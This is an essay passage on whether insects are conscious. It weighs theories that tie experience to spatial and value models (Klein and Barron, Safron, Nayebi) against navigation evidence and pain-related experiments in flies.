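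Cruse and Schilling (2013), in *How and to what end may consciousness contribute to action?*, describe reaCog, an artificial neural network that uses insect-like navigation and controls a six-legged robot walking over unpredictable ground. It can also invent new movements and plan ahead by internal simulation, which is more than anyone has shown in a desert ant. Cruse and Schilling argue that we can discuss how such a system works without considering felt experience. If they are right, anyone who thinks a model of body and surroundings is sufficient for experience must either accept that reaCog may have experiences or say what its model lacks.

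In a separate commentary, *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?* (2016), Key argued that a conscious brain must also model its own activity. As Klein and Barron quote him, a conscious nervous system needs "observer neural networks" that can introspect and represent the brain's own sensory processing. Klein and Barron object that this comes close to putting a second brain inside the first. If it only means that some circuits summarise sensory signals or feed back on earlier stages, insects have such circuits.

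Like Klein and Barron, *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* accepts that the debate should compare how brains process information, not which regions they have. But it sets a more exact requirement, a hierarchy of forward models, and concludes that flies can't feel pain because the fruit fly's brain lacks the connections for such a hierarchy. Both sides connect experience with modelling but require different models, so they reach opposite conclusions about flies.

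### A shared framework for choosing actions

Klein and Barron have since changed what they require of the model. *Phenomenal interface theory* (Klein and Barron, 2025) starts from the choices a foraging bee has to make, such as whether to collect nectar or pollen, whether to carry on or go home, and whether to approach a flower or avoid it because a predator is near. The value of each action depends on her hunger, her colony's needs, her past experience and where everything is. To compare the actions, her brain has to put all this information into a common framework and estimate each action's value in several respects at once. Klein and Barron call the system that does this a phenomenal interface, and they think it gives the bee a point of view from which things matter to her.

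The 2016 papers described a neural simulation of the animal in space. The new theory needs only a representation of the world "from here" that separates the bee's own movements from everything else, not a simple map or a detailed three-dimensional picture. In the terms used earlier, this is a state representation joined to a set of values. It needn't include a transition model, because a system can learn by trial and error how good its actions are without learning what each one leads to. Klein and Barron do think insects make some predictions.

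The theory does not count some simpler systems as conscious. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, hunger changes the response to food and competing drives inhibit one another, but these processes run largely in parallel and never enter a common framework. Klein and Barron also doubt that slime moulds or cleaning robots qualify, even if someone could describe their behaviour in the same terms. On their view, a conscious system has to solve the problem through a particular transformation of its inputs, which nobody has yet identified.

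This avoids making thermostats conscious, but it makes the theory hard to test. Until someone describes the transformation, we can't check whether a bee performs it and a robot doesn't. Klein and Barron say they assume that activity in such a structure is sufficient for consciousness and don't try to prove it. They compare themselves to the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who used genes' positions on chromosomes to explain why some traits tend to be inherited together, before anyone knew how chromosomes carried heredity. The comparison is only partly helpful, because Morgan could check his explanation by counting the traits of offspring. No empirical method is available for establishing whether another species is conscious, as Overgaard (2021) notes in *Insect Consciousness*. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, review work on insects' emotions,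 attention, predictions and sleep, and agree that this work can't yet give formal certainty. They add that even in people, researchers disagree about which combination of abilities and brain activity produces consciousness.

### Space, time and cause

In *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, Safron (2022) argues that consciousness requires a model with more structure. According to two popular theories, consciousness depends on how far a system integrates information, or on how widely it makes information available to its parts. Safron thinks integration and availability are both necessary but not sufficient. In his view, the system must also control a body that acts in the world, and its model must be coherent about where things are in relation to one another, how they change over time, and what regularities those changes follow. Without this, he argues, the system would have no world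 to experience.

Like Lorenz, Safron starts from Kant, but is more cautious about what inheritance provides. Largely innate mechanisms may organise experience without having any experiential content themselves, because they may not yet produce a coherent enough world. The ring of direction cells that a rat pup has before it starts exploring could be an example. On Safron's view, the ring alone wouldn't let the pup experience a direction. The theory still allows an inherited model to contribute to experience later.

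A thermostat clearly fails Safron's test because a stored temperature doesn't place anything in space. The desert ant is harder to judge. Its home vector relates two places, changes over time and responds predictably to the ant's steps, but a single vector represents very little of the world. Safron leaves open how much coherence an animal needs to be conscious. He also expects that the route representations in the human hippocampus never enter experience directly, because they lack the necessary sensory links. If he is right, proving that honeybees have a cognitive map wouldn't show that they experience it.

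His account of the human brain also conflicts with Klein and Barron's. He puts the necessary and sufficient conditions for a conscious model of self and world in the rear part of the cortex, while they put the capacity for experience below the cortex. Both theories hold that experience depends on a model of an embodied agent, but they disagree about where that model is, even in people.

### Navigation as evidence

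Rethink Priorities' *Features Relevant to Invertebrate Sentience, Part 3* treats as plausible, but does not assume, the idea that consciousness evolved to give animals a spatial model centred on themselves. It then assesses how much different kinds of navigation should count as evidence of consciousness.

Finding its way around a familiar area is weak evidence that an animal is conscious, because robots and some single-celled organisms can do it. Crossing unfamiliar ground is stronger evidence. Sleepwalkers can get from the bedroom to the kitchen but generally can't find their way through places they don't know, which suggests that people need consciousness to navigate unfamiliar places but not familiar ones. Rethink Priorities calls this evidence circumstantial, and adds that slime moulds, which have no brain, can solve mazes in a sense.

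A loggerhead hatchling may cross unfamiliar ocean using only an inherited response to magnetic fields. People may need consciousness in unfamiliar places because they have no such response to rely on. How new a place is to an animal is therefore a poor guide to the kind of information it is using.

Detours are better evidence of a model, because an animal that loses sight of its goal while going around a barrier has to keep some record of where the goal is. Researchers have seen jumping spiders, octopuses and desert ants make such detours. But spatial memory isn't always stored inside the organism. A slime mould leaves a trail of slime and avoids it while there is fresh ground to explore, so the trail serves as its memory of where it has been.

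Two blog readers disagreed about the same inference. One argued that an animal needs a predictive model of the world and itself to navigate efficiently, since it can't plan the best path between obstacles without knowing its own size. The other replied that such a model requires perception, memory and cognition, but not consciousness. The first agreed that this was true if consciousness meant more than a predictive model that includes oneself, but saw no reason to define it that way.

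The first reader's claim about navigation is too strong. Lu and Webb's simulated robot learned efficient routes around obstacles without storing the obstacles' locations. An animal's size can also be built into a steering rule without being represented, much as an ant's rule depends on its stride length without representing it. The claim about consciousness is a proposed definition of the word. If we accept it, an animal with the right model counts as conscious, but we still don't know whether it feels anything, which was the other reader's question.

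### The step that the theorems leave out

Nayebi applies the results on general agents to this question in a 2026 essay about AI. His theorems support the step from capability to world models, memory and variables that resemble emotions. He calls the further step from these structures to first-person experience a major open problem.

He nevertheless thinks the unproven step is reasonable. He used to think intelligence and consciousness could be independent, but now believes robust agency may imply at least minimal consciousness. One of his reasons is that an agent can't predict the results of its actions without a model of itself.

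That kind of self-model can include very little about the animal itself. For example, the transition model of the 25-square grid has no entry describing the animal that takes the steps. An agent whose size or strength affected the results of its actions might have to represent and predict those traits too, but the theorems don't imply that predicting them feels like anything.

Variables that resemble emotions raise a similar problem. Nayebi proves that an agent must track which situation it is in to do well at a mixture of tasks that call for different behaviour. He compares this to how fear or alertness changes an animal's overall behaviour. But a thermostat with winter heating and summer cooling settings also has a variable that changes its response to the same temperature. Nayebi accepts that it is unclear whether AI systems with such "functional emotions" feel them.

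He doubts that thermostats and video-game characters are conscious, partly because they don't pursue distant goals and so don't need a world model. But a system can have a world model without needing one. For example, an engineer built a small transition model into the thermostat with two stored heating rates.

When a reader objected that the results were about computation and not consciousness, Nayebi pointed to his argument that consciousness must be a computation. He says that brains are physical and that every finite physical process is a computation, so the question is which computations are conscious. Many people would dispute this, but even those who accept it need another premise to connect the theorems to consciousness, namely that the structures the theorems require are among the conscious ones. The theorems are about success at tasks, and more theorems of that kind would not establish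 this premise.

### Pleasure, pain and moral status

On some views of moral status, an animal matters for its own sake only if things can feel good or bad to it. Rethink Priorities calls such experiences "valenced" and notes that a creature could have experiences without any being valenced. On these views, anyone arguing from a world model to moral status would have to show both that the model comes with experience and that some of that experience is pleasant or unpleasant.

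A spatial model doesn't provide the second part of the argument, that the animal likes or dislikes things. Suppose an ant experienced the direction of its nest but never liked or disliked anything. On these views, carrying it 100 metres east wouldn't make its life worse, even though it would walk to the wrong place. People who think that any experience gives an animal moral status need only the first part, that the animal has experiences. Smithsonian Magazine's *Do Insects Have Consciousness?* reports that the bioethicist Peter Singer thought we were still far from insect rights, but that the possibility of insects having inner lives raised the ethical stakes.

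Klein and Barron's newer theory comes closer, because its model includes values. In fruit flies, for example, hunger signals make food-related smells attractive only when the fly needs to eat. But a value can guide a choice without being felt. The imaginary animal on the grid could avoid bad food by changing a stored reward, whether or not it felt disgust.

Other experiments address pleasure and pain more directly. Fruit flies learn to avoid a smell that comes just before an electric shock and to approach one that comes just after it, as if the second smell meant relief. Flies shaken repeatedly over several days, with no way to stop it, consume much less of a sweet substance they normally like. Rethink Priorities treats this loss of interest as modest evidence of an unpleasant emotional state, but also gives a reason not to take such results at face value. A single cockroach leg, attached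 only to its local cluster of nerve cells, learns to stay lifted to avoid shocks, and it learns more slowly if it has first received shocks it couldn't control, which would look like helplessness in a whole animal.

The experiments on shocked and shaken flies don't depend on how well a fly can navigate. A working compass may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a fly to suffer from being shaken.
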